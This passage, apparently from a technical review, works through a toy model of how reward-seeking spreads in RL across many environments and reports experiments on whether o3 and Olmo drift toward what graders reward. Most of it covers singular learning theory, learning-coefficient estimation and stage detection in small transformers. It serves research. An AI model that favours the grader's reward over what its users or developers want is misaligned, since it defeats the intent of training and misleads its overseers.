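A toy calculation, separate from their framework, shows how such a pressure can arise. Suppose a single adjustable number $z$ sets the probability $p$ that a model shows some trait, with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Attempts with the trait earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than attempts without it. Moving $z$ in the direction that raises the average reward gives

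$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta,\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta .$$

The trait spreads if $\Delta$ is positive, but slowly while it is rare, because the model seldom shows it and so is seldom rewarded for it. At $p=0.01$, it spreads about 640 times more slowly than at $p=0.5$. While $p$ is small, the equation is approximately $dp/dt=\eta\Delta p^2$, and the trait begins to spread quickly after a time of about $1/(\eta\Delta p_0)$, where $p_0$ is its starting probability.

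Now divide the same amount of training equally among $K$ environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets $1/K$ of the training, so it takes $K$ times as long to take off. A general strategy benefits from all of the training, provided that whatever the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. If the two earn the same extra reward, the general strategy takes off first when

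$$K>\frac{p_{\text{trick}}}{p_{\text{general}}}.$$

If the model initially uses the trick in one attempt in 100 and the general strategy in one in 10,000, the general strategy becomes dominant when there are more than 100 environments, as long as training lasts long enough for it to spread. After that, the trick earns no extra reward and stops spreading.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, uses its own toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is at the start. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, as in the calculation above.

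These results depend on the assumption that what a model learns from one grader carries over to others. If it had to learn to score well with each grader separately, variety would give reward-seeking no advantage. The argument also applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including doing each task as its designers intended. Variety favours reward-seeking over honest work only if reward-seeking earns more reward, starts out more common or is easier to learn.

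### Evidence on reward-seeking

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a way to measure reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run. They used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behavior the grader would reward.

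In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Both results can be right, since the models and their training differ, but they show that RL does not always produce a measurable shift towards the grader.

Both experiments compare a model at different stages of training, so neither tests the prediction about variety, which concerns runs of equal size with different numbers of environments.

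### How far each is from a deployed model

The image theory was possible because one can write a formula for the optimum of the training objective from the training set. Kamb and Ganguli only had to add the right limitations. They could also compare individual images by giving the formula and the network the same starting noise. RL on a language model has no such formula, because the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it learns. A theory of traits avoids this difficulty by predicting how often one kind of behaviour occurs, rather than individual outputs.

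The image theory applies to images of about a thousand pixels and networks without attention, so it is far from describing commercial image generators. Kamb and Ganguli say that more complex data need attention and a compressed internal version of the image, and their theory covers neither. Using the formula also requires the full training set.

Research on RL traits is closer to deployed systems because it studies the kind of training that developers use on language models. But explaining why a trait spread is easier than forecasting that it will. A forecast in the toy calculation requires the trait's starting probability. Observing a one-in-10,000 strategy about ten times would require examining 100,000 attempts and recognizing the strategy whenever it appeared.

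Extrapolation avoids that problem, as it does for scaling laws. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the main part of the weight change during RL evolves linearly, in tests on 13 language models and 10 training algorithms. Extrapolating this change from early training made RL up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. The method predicts the final weights, but not which traits the finished model will have.

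## What singular learning theory predicts and how its key quantity is measured

Many different settings of a model's weights compute the same function, so it is hard to tell from the weights how complicated the model's solution is. *Singular learning theory* (SLT) is a mathematical theory of models with this redundancy. Its central quantity, the *learning coefficient* $\lambda$, replaces the number of weights as a measure of complexity. Sumio Watanabe defined it in 2001.

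### Why counting weights overstates complexity

Doubling all the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out of it doesn't change the function the network computes. Other redundancies depend on the data. If a unit outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights have no effect, and if two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

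Statisticians call a model *regular* if different weights always give different predictions and every small change to the weights has a first-order effect on the predictions. A model that fails either condition is *singular*, and neural networks fail both. In classical statistics, a regular model with $d$ weights has a complexity of $d/2$ at every solution, whereas the complexity of a singular model can differ between solutions.

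To measure it, take all the weights near a solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's own, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume they fill. Watanabe showed that as $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. Halving $\varepsilon$ then divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify a solution to the finer tolerance. Three simple losses show how this works:

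| Loss | Region with loss below $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Shrinkage when $\varepsilon$ falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| $w^4$ | length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 10-fold |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 10,000-fold |

The losses $w^2$ and $w_1^2+w_2^2$ are regular, and their coefficients are half the number of weights. The loss $w^4$ has one weight, but its coefficient is only 1/4. Sharpness can't distinguish $w^4$ from a completely flat loss, because both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum.

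A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, $a$ and $b$, is singular too. If the correct product is $ab=1$, the solutions form a curve. The loss rises only when the weights move off the curve, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 even though the network has two weights.

### Free energy and the switch between solutions

Watanabe's main theorem concerns *Bayesian* learning, which produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. It starts from a prior probability for every setting $w$ and multiplies it by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples (not the width) and $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on them. Rescaling the result so that the total probability is 1 gives the *posterior*.

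To find how much of the posterior lies near a particular solution with loss $L$, note that weights whose loss exceeds $L$ by much more than $1/n$ have negligible probability. The remaining weights fill a volume of about $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The region's share of the posterior is therefore proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of this is the *free energy*:

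$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n .$$

The solution with the lowest free energy has most of the probability. The loss term grows faster with $n$ than the complexity term, so more data can shift the posterior from a simple solution to a more accurate, complex one. Suppose that a simple solution has loss 0.10 and $\lambda=10$, and a complex one has loss 0.08 and $\lambda=30$. Their free energies are equal when

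$$0.02\,n=20\log n,$$

which gives $n\approx 9{,}100$.

| Examples $n$ | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 287 |
| 8,500 | 940 | 951 |
| 9,500 | 1,042 | 1,035 |
| 20,000 | 2,099 | 1,897 |

The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 8,500 examples the simple solution is more than 50,000 times as probable as the complex one, and at 9,500 the complex one is about 900 times as probable as the simple one. The formula leaves out constants, and if they favoured the simple solution by 10 units, the switch would come about 560 examples later.

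The coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected error above the unavoidable minimum is $\lambda/n$ to leading order, so a model with half the coefficient needs half the data to reach the same excess error.

Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover stochastic gradient descent. The theorem describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows, while a training run changes one set of weights over a growing number of steps, often on a fixed data set. The free energy formula contains no step count, so it can't predict when anything happens in training.

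### Two kinds of transition in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the two processes in a network small enough for exact calculation. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct all six from those two. It represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in its best solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. It has 18 weights, 12 for the arrows and six that shift the outputs.

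For the hexagon, Chen and colleagues derived a loss of 0.048 and $\lambda=8.5$. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so $\lambda$ is half of 17. For the pentagon, they derived a loss of 0.069 and $\lambda=7$. Here the network ignores the sixth input, which frees three more parameters and lowers $\lambda$ by 1.5.

The pentagon should therefore dominate the posterior when data are scarce and the hexagon when data are plentiful. The free energy formula predicts that the switch happens at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for many values of $n$, using ten data sets each time, and sorted the samples by shape. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples. The prediction succeeded, though in a tiny model, and this was uncertain beforehand because the formula is only guaranteed for very large $n$. Below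 about 400 examples the shapes became hard to classify, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the agreement there.

They then trained the same network by SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly between them. The plateaus matched the losses of the polygons and their variants, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose each time the loss fell. But SGD never made the switch from pentagon to hexagon that stood out in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that this switch may be possible for SGD but very improbable at any one step. A posterior can shift its probability between distant solutions, whereas SGD has to follow a path from one to the other.

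They proposed the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which holds that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. A Bayesian transition need not have a matching transition in training, so the missing hexagon doesn't refute the hypothesis. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the observed transitions and was inconclusive for those two.

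A rise in $\lambda$ at each drop in the loss is fairly weak evidence that the Bayesian theory governs training. Daniel Murfet, one of the paper's authors, argued in a forum comment that for large enough $n$ the only real obstacle to a matching Bayesian transition is that $\lambda$ might not increase. In practice, then, the hypothesis predicts that complexity rises as loss falls. Other theories predict this too, including the theory of deep linear networks, which learn one mode after another.

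*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) addresses the gap theoretically by studying gradient descent with added random noise and a small learning rate. The noise makes the weights drift among equally good solutions, and a force pulls them from less singular regions towards more singular ones, becoming extremely strong near the more singular regions. Bayesian learning also favours more singular solutions. But the noise in SGD comes from the choice of examples and has a different structure from the added noise.

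### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for most networks. Watanabe published a way to estimate it from posterior samples in 2013, but as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out, people had used it for the coefficient of the whole model. In a large network, that would require a sampler to find the best solutions anywhere in weight space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the method to the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), the coefficient at the particular weights $w^*$ that training has reached. Their procedure has four steps:

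1. Start at $w^*$ and add a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$, which acts as a tether and keeps the samples nearby.
2. Multiply the total loss $nL_n(w)$ by an *inverse temperature* $\beta=1/\log n$, which flattens the posterior and lets the samples spread out.
3. Draw samples by *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, adds the pull of the tether, and then adds random noise.
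4. Average the loss over the samples, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left[\,\text{average of }L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\right].$$

With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

The reason this works follows from the definition of $\lambda$. Write $t$ for $n\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ for the rise in loss. Since the volume grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the amount of weight space at exactly $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$, and the posterior multiplies this by $e^{-t\varepsilon}$. The average rise is then

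$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda}e^{-t\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-t\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{\lambda}{t},$$

and multiplying by $t$ recovers $\lambda$. A simple solution is one where random movement does little damage.

When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated local coefficient and raised test accuracy, as expected of a measure of complexity. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that this link between the coefficient and performance on new data is supported by experiments but not yet guaranteed by a theorem.

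### Calibration against known answers

Deep linear networks are the main large models whose coefficient theorists can calculate. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on such networks with up to 100 million weights, but they compared its estimates with the smallest coefficient of any solution, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient of the solution they had. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed solutions with exactly known coefficients. They tested five sampling algorithms on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, taking 50,000 steps per estimate.

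Every algorithm gave the right answer on average at some step size, but with plain SGLD, many runs broke down numerically at the step sizes that were accurate on average. Versions of SGLD that adapt the step for each weight, as RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked solutions by complexity more accurately, which is often all that researchers need.

The remaining errors depended on the type of solution. In networks of up to about 10,000 weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland could also calculate the coefficients of less singular solutions. For these solutions, plain SGLD was accurate, but the adaptive versions gave values that were too high, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. For the most singular solutions, plain SGLD gave values that were too low. Someone with an ordinary network can't simply correct for these errors, because they don't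 know how singular its solution is.

Deep linear networks also do not cover every kind of singularity. Their coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In general, that value is only an upper limit. For the loss $w^4$, for example, half the number of directions is 1/2, but the coefficient is 1/4. An estimator could therefore pass this calibration and still fail on the more extreme singularities that other networks may have.

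### Faults that users of the estimator concede

The mathematics behind $\lambda$ is rigorous, but the guarantee for the estimator assumes perfect samples from the posterior. Standard proofs that SGLD produces such samples require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance in parameter space. Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that every deep linear network with more than one layer violates this condition, because the loss of a network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$. So SGLD's success on these networks is unexplained.

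Even where sampling works, the step size biases the estimate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of this bias as an open problem. Cai (2026) calculated it for the loss $w^2$ in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. The correct value is 0.5, but the estimate tends to 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that step size. In practice, people tune the step size until the sampler is stable. The five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes that differed by a factor of 300.

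Applying the estimator to large language models raises further problems. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used it on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They acknowledge that the estimates change with the inverse temperature $\beta$, although in theory the factor $n\beta$ should cancel its effect. The only theoretically justified value, $1/\log n$, was too small for stable sampling, so they set $n\beta$ to 30 and the tether strength $\gamma$ to 300.

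A quadratic loss shows why such choices matter. Each direction with curvature $s$ should add 1/2 to the coefficient, but with a tether it adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{s}{s+\gamma/(n\beta)} .$$

At these settings $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is 10, so a direction with curvature 1 adds only 0.045 to the estimate, which therefore comes mostly from the steep directions. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) similarly concludes that, for models of text, an estimate made at a lower inverse temperature picks up only coarser patterns in the data.

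The resulting estimates were in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. Their paper includes a theorem that specifying a good enough model takes about $\lambda\log n$ units of information, plus a constant. With $\lambda=500$ and 300 billion examples, that comes to 2.4 kilobytes, which is far too little for a language model unless the constant is enormous. The tether may partly explain the low estimates. Short sampling may also contribute, since these runs took 100 or 200 steps where the calibration runs took 50,000. Longer runs would take a lot of computing time, because a single estimate for the largest model already took about three and a half hours on a powerful chip.

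Urdshals and colleagues therefore compared estimates only between different points in one model's training, with fixed settings. As an independent check, they used *quantization*, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. A simple solution should tolerate coarser rounding. They found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number increased almost exactly in line with the estimated coefficient ($R^2$ of at least 0.98).

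The agreement is encouraging but less impressive than it looks in the figure. The fits leave out some checkpoints. More importantly, both quantities rise steadily during training, and any two such quantities will be strongly correlated. Other forms of compression gave less regular results. Removing random attention heads, for example, produced loss curves too jagged to use. The check is evidence that the estimates change in the right direction, but it can't show that their size is right.

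Researchers nevertheless use changes in the estimate to look for stages in transformer training. For this purpose, whether the estimate rises or falls matters more than its value.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

Estimating complexity during training is harder because most checkpoints are not at a minimum of the loss. Where the loss still slopes downwards, the sampler drifts towards lower loss. If the average loss over its samples falls below the starting loss, the estimated complexity is negative. In Cai's tests on small networks learning MNIST, the standard estimate averaged −3,161 after one pass through the data and 253 after forty.

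Cai avoids subtracting the starting loss by using an approach that Toru Imai proposed in 2019. In the calculation above, the rise in loss has an average of $\lambda/t$ and a variance of $\lambda/t^2$, so multiplying the variance by $t^2$ also gives $\lambda$, and the variance doesn't depend on the starting loss. But estimating the loss from small batches adds variance, which the factor $t^2$ greatly magnifies. Measuring the loss several times at the *same* weights shows how much variance the batches add, which can then be subtracted. On an artificial quadratic loss, where $\lambda$ is 0.5, the uncorrected variance gave 6.8 and the corrected one gave 0.58. About 70% of the remaining error came from the finite step size.

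On MNIST, the uncorrected measure fell in all five networks between passes 40 and 100, while the corrected measure rose. Cai doesn't claim that the corrected measure is the learning coefficient. A linear slope with no curvature also produces variance, by an amount that depends on the tether, and the late rise disappeared when Cai removed the variation that a linear slope could explain. The method solves the problem of noisy measurements, but it doesn't establish how to define complexity away from a minimum.

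Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, propose to remove known redundancies before any sampling. In an attention head, the scores depend only on the product of two matrices, one for queries and one for keys. Anyone can multiply one of them by an invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the other. If each has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, this leaves $k^2$ directions in which nothing changes, and when the head uses its full capacity the exact coefficient is

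$$\lambda=\frac{2dk-k^2}{2}.$$

For $d=512$ and $k=64$ this gives 30,720, compared with 32,768 from counting weights, so this symmetry alone reduces the complexity by only about 6%. Heads that use less than their full capacity are more singular and need a separate calculation. The formulas also assume that the rest of the network is frozen and that the head learns from a "teacher" of the same form. Researchers can still use them to test their samplers against known answers for a component of real transformers.

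## Detecting stages of development with singular learning theory

The size of an estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) is unreliable, but its rises and falls may still show when a network changes how it works. Researchers have used them to divide training runs into stages. Their studies bear on four claims, listed here from best supported to least: that training happens in stages, that the LLC marks the boundaries between them, that it does so before the network's behaviour changes, and that singular learning theory predicts which stages will occur and when.

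### Reading stages off a curve

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained two small transformers and estimated the LLC throughout training. The first was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights. The second, with about 50,000 weights, learned *in-context linear regression*. Each input is a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule that changes from one series to the next, so the network has to work out the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next one.

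They treated each plateau in the LLC curve as a boundary between stages. The idea comes from the free energy formula, which describes a posterior that stays near one solution and then switches to another with lower loss and a higher LLC. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and looked for points where the slope was at or near zero. This can be automated, but the result depends on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and how small a slope counts as zero.

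Both networks went through five stages. Hoogland and colleagues then searched for changes in behaviour and internal structure during each one:

| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Began to use word position; improved on common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
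| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed; predictions made better use of earlier text |
| Language | from 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Got worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalization layer fell to zero |
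| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | from 320,000 | No significant change found |

*Induction heads* work with the previous-token heads to complete patterns that have already occurred. For example, once the name "Dursley" has appeared in a passage, the model can complete it when its first letter appears again.

The LLC calculation uses none of these other measurements, so its agreement with them is real evidence. Some of the agreement is quite precise. The language model's predictions were closest to a simple table of word-pair frequencies at about step 900, and deleting its information about word position made almost no difference until then. Other changes were gradual, and Hoogland and colleagues looked for them after drawing the boundaries. A network changes in many ways at once, so some measure would probably change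 during any long stretch of training.

The boundaries were fairly repeatable. In five language runs with different random starts, the first four stages always appeared, though the last stage split further in three runs. All five regression runs had the same five stages.

The free energy formula readily explains a stage in which the LLC rises as the loss falls. But the LLC fell in the language model's third stage and in the regression network's third and fourth. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that some of the regression network's weights went to zero and made many others irrelevant to the output. They call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

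### Would a simpler measurement do?

The loss curve requires no extra computation, whereas estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the language model took about 200 hours on a powerful chip. Later runs used fewer samples and took about two hours on a different kind of chip. In the regression network, the loss curve clearly shows two of the four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000. It doesn't show the language model's boundaries as clearly, so the LLC added information there. Measures of word-pair prediction or induction would also have shown the changes, but unlike the LLC, they require knowing in advance what to look for.

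Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the regression network's loss, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the sum of all its eigenvalues. These measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature also began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. Calling the curvature measures worse assumes that the LLC's boundaries are the right ones, but the downturn at step 20,000 might be a real change that the LLC did not detect.

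In another small network, simpler statistics detected the stages as well as the LLC did. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. During roughly the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Then both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally, the heads divided the numbers between them, and the LLC and the loss both fell. The rank of the heads' matrices, which counts the independent directions they use, fell too, and Urdshals and Urdshals date the start of the last stage from that drop.

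The division of labour between heads appeared even without weight decay, so the network doesn't need a penalty on large weights to reach a simpler solution. The kind of specialization depended on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists. The heads split the range when the average gap was 4.7, but when it was 2.2, one head eventually began to suppress what the other copied. Urdshals and Urdshals found this dependence on gap size by varying the data, not by deriving it from the theory.

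### Following single attention heads

A single number for a whole network can't show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore measured one attention head at a time in the same kind of language model, letting the sampler move only that head's weights. They could also compute the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much of the head's complexity relates to that text.

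They classified the heads by their behavior at the end of training. Some attended to the previous token or the current one, some were induction heads, and the rest mostly memorized *multigrams*, common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. They separately used a clustering algorithm to group the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, and the two groupings matched. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule had lower LLCs, and heads that memorized more multigrams had higher ones.

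Wang and colleagues also predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on general text, because code often repeats names and syntax, and that heads that memorize multigrams uncommon in code would have a lower one. Both predictions held. Two induction heads with almost identical LLCs on general text also differed on code, which suggested that one of them specialized in code-like patterns. A separate experiment supported this. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn, the model's predictions that worsened most without the suspected code head involved more punctuation and special characters.

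Wang and colleagues also computed the LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. The results began to diverge from those on ordinary text around the third stage. This divergence led them to evidence of a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in both layers work together to predict more complex multigrams. They can't guarantee that the LLC values are accurate, but they have reason to trust the order in which the LLC ranks the heads.

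### Does the LLC change first?

A measure that changes before behaviour does could serve as a warning. Plateaus are poorly suited to this because nobody can recognize one until the curve starts moving again. In the language model, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before any measurable change in the outputs or attention patterns. But Hoogland and colleagues found this by comparing the heads' weight matrices, not from the LLC, whose boundaries roughly coincided with changes in behaviour.

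*Grokking* offers a better test. A network that groks fits its training data early but does badly on new examples for a long time before abruptly improving on them. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53 (to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 53). On average over 100 random starts, the LLC rose, peaked before test accuracy jumped, and then declined. They computed the LLC from training data alone, yet it changed while training accuracy barely did.

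However, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed nearly the same path as the LLC and also peaked before the jump. The two measures diverged only after the network had learned to generalize, when the LLC kept falling and the eigenvalue sum rose. The LLC therefore had no clear advantage over this older, simpler measure as a warning of grokking. A usable warning would also have to work in a single run, without averaging over 100 random starts.

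### Predicting which solution comes next

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to explain why some networks learn a general method and later stop using it. They trained transformers with about 2.65 million weights on the regression task, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of $M$. A network can use ridge regression, which works for any rule, or memorize the list and judge which rule fits best. Memorizing always gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but the advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

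With very few rules, the networks memorized them without first behaving like ridge regression. With 16 to 128 rules, they behaved like ridge regression at first and then switched to memorizing. With 362 or more, they came to behave like ridge regression and didn't switch.

The free energy formula suggests a reason for the detour. A short list is easy to memorize, so memorizing is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression. With a longer list, memorizing is still more accurate but also more complex, so training should favor ridge regression at first. This explanation requires the LLC of the memorizing networks to grow with $M$ and overtake that of ridge regression at about the value of $M$ where the detour begins, and the estimates showed this. Other researchers had already observed the detour before it was explained this way, but the explanation also implied the crossing, which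 could have turned out false.

Two findings fit less well. The LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising above 32 rules, possibly because they had not fully memorized the list. The formula also implies that ridge regression must always be replaced eventually, but with long lists it never was. Carroll and colleagues could not decide between several explanations, including too little training, too small a network, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

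Another team derived its predictions before testing them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, with loss replaced by *regret*, the gap between an agent's average reward and the best possible. The theory led the researchers to expect plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret, with the LLC rising at each drop. They trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In the main experiment the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. They estimated the LLC in 25 runs:

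| Policy | Average LLC |
|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 |
| Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

The LLC rose as predicted, but this is a fairly undemanding test because researchers already knew that reinforcement learning can proceed in stages, and other theories also predict that complexity grows with performance. The drops in regret would have shown the same boundaries between stages. The theory also didn't specify the corner-seeking policy in advance. The researchers identified it by watching the agents, and with some settings every run skipped it.

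Cullen and colleagues made the most specific predictions. For a network with $K$ hidden units that adds modulo $p$, they derived

$$\lambda=\tfrac12K(3p-1)$$

for the solution that generalizes. The final LLC did grow linearly with both $K$ and $p$. A hackathon project had already found the linear growth with $p$ in 2023, so the new success was the dependence on width.

Their explanation of grokking also requires the generalizing solution to be simpler than the memorizing one, and the formulas don't establish that. With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, the formulas give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution and about 80,900 for the generalizing one. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the calculation for memorizing treats the hidden layer as frozen. A generalizing network that effectively used only some of its hidden units would have a lower LLC than the formula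 gives, but it would have to use fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 to get below even the higher memorizing figure. The measured LLC did fall during grokking, but the formulas did not predict this.

### Predicting when

The free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner should switch from a simple policy to a better one at a particular number of examples. The gridworld team didn't use it to predict when their networks would switch, because nobody knows how training steps correspond to the number of examples in the formula. They instead fitted a formula to the step at which the agents began to head for the corner:

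$$\text{steps}\approx-180+688\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of episodes in which the cheese could be anywhere, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, which determines how much the agent loses by arriving late. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$, the formula gives about 990 steps. Its worst error was about 9%, which is impressive, but all three constants were fitted rather than derived from singular learning theory.

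*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, from December 2025, has the most direct test of timing. It adapts a law from chemistry to propose that the time between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the time was only weakly related to the change in free energy. The direction of the relationship is also unclear. If the temperature in the paper's formula is positive, the time should rise with the change in free energy, but the paper counts an observed fall as support. In 60 runs of a toy network like the one that draws polygons, the time rose or fell with the change in free energy depending on the method used to detect transitions, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

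A more basic problem with the test is that the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the starting and end states, not on the difference in energy between them. The paper leaves estimating such barriers in networks to future work. Even a strong relationship would not have been a forecast, because the free energy of the generalizing solution came from networks that had already grokked.

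### The case for using it in AI safety

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that AI safety needs a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure. Several of them belong to Timaeus, a research group whose members also worked on most of the studies above. They point out that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently in new situations. Tests alone therefore can't guarantee safety. Developers mostly try to make models safe by choosing the data and feedback they learn from, which shapes the internal structure only indirectly.

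The free energy formula adds a reason for concern, because even perfect training data might not be enough. Suppose that the intended behaviour has the lowest loss, but a simpler shortcut does almost as well. A Bayesian learner will prefer the shortcut as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\Delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the intended behaviour and $\Delta L$ is its advantage in loss. If $\Delta\lambda$ is 1,000 and $\Delta L$ is 0.001, the shortcut dominates until there are about 17 million examples. A shortcut that fails only in rare situations costs less on average. If $\Delta L$ is 0.0001, it dominates until about 190 million.

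Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose two lines of research in response. One would put the tools for inspecting networks on a firmer mathematical basis. In the other, which they call *patterning*, researchers would design training data to produce particular internal structures.

They also respond to the view that trial and error will be enough, as it has been so far. They reply that engineers built the first steam engines without a theory of heat, but needed one when higher pressures led to fatal accidents. The comparison supports having some theory of deep learning, though not necessarily this one. Others object that networks are too complicated to understand as well as safety requires. They point to recent successes in finding interpretable features inside language models, but concede that this view may be right.

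A more immediate difficulty is that the argument describes Bayesian learning. To apply it to real training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the solutions gradient descent favors change with the number of steps much as the solutions a posterior favors change with the number of examples. The ridge-regression experiments support this for short lists of rules but not for long ones. The studies of stages are also limited in scale, and their largest network has about 3 million weights. The LLC estimates for the much larger Pythia models come from a study of compression that did not look for stages.

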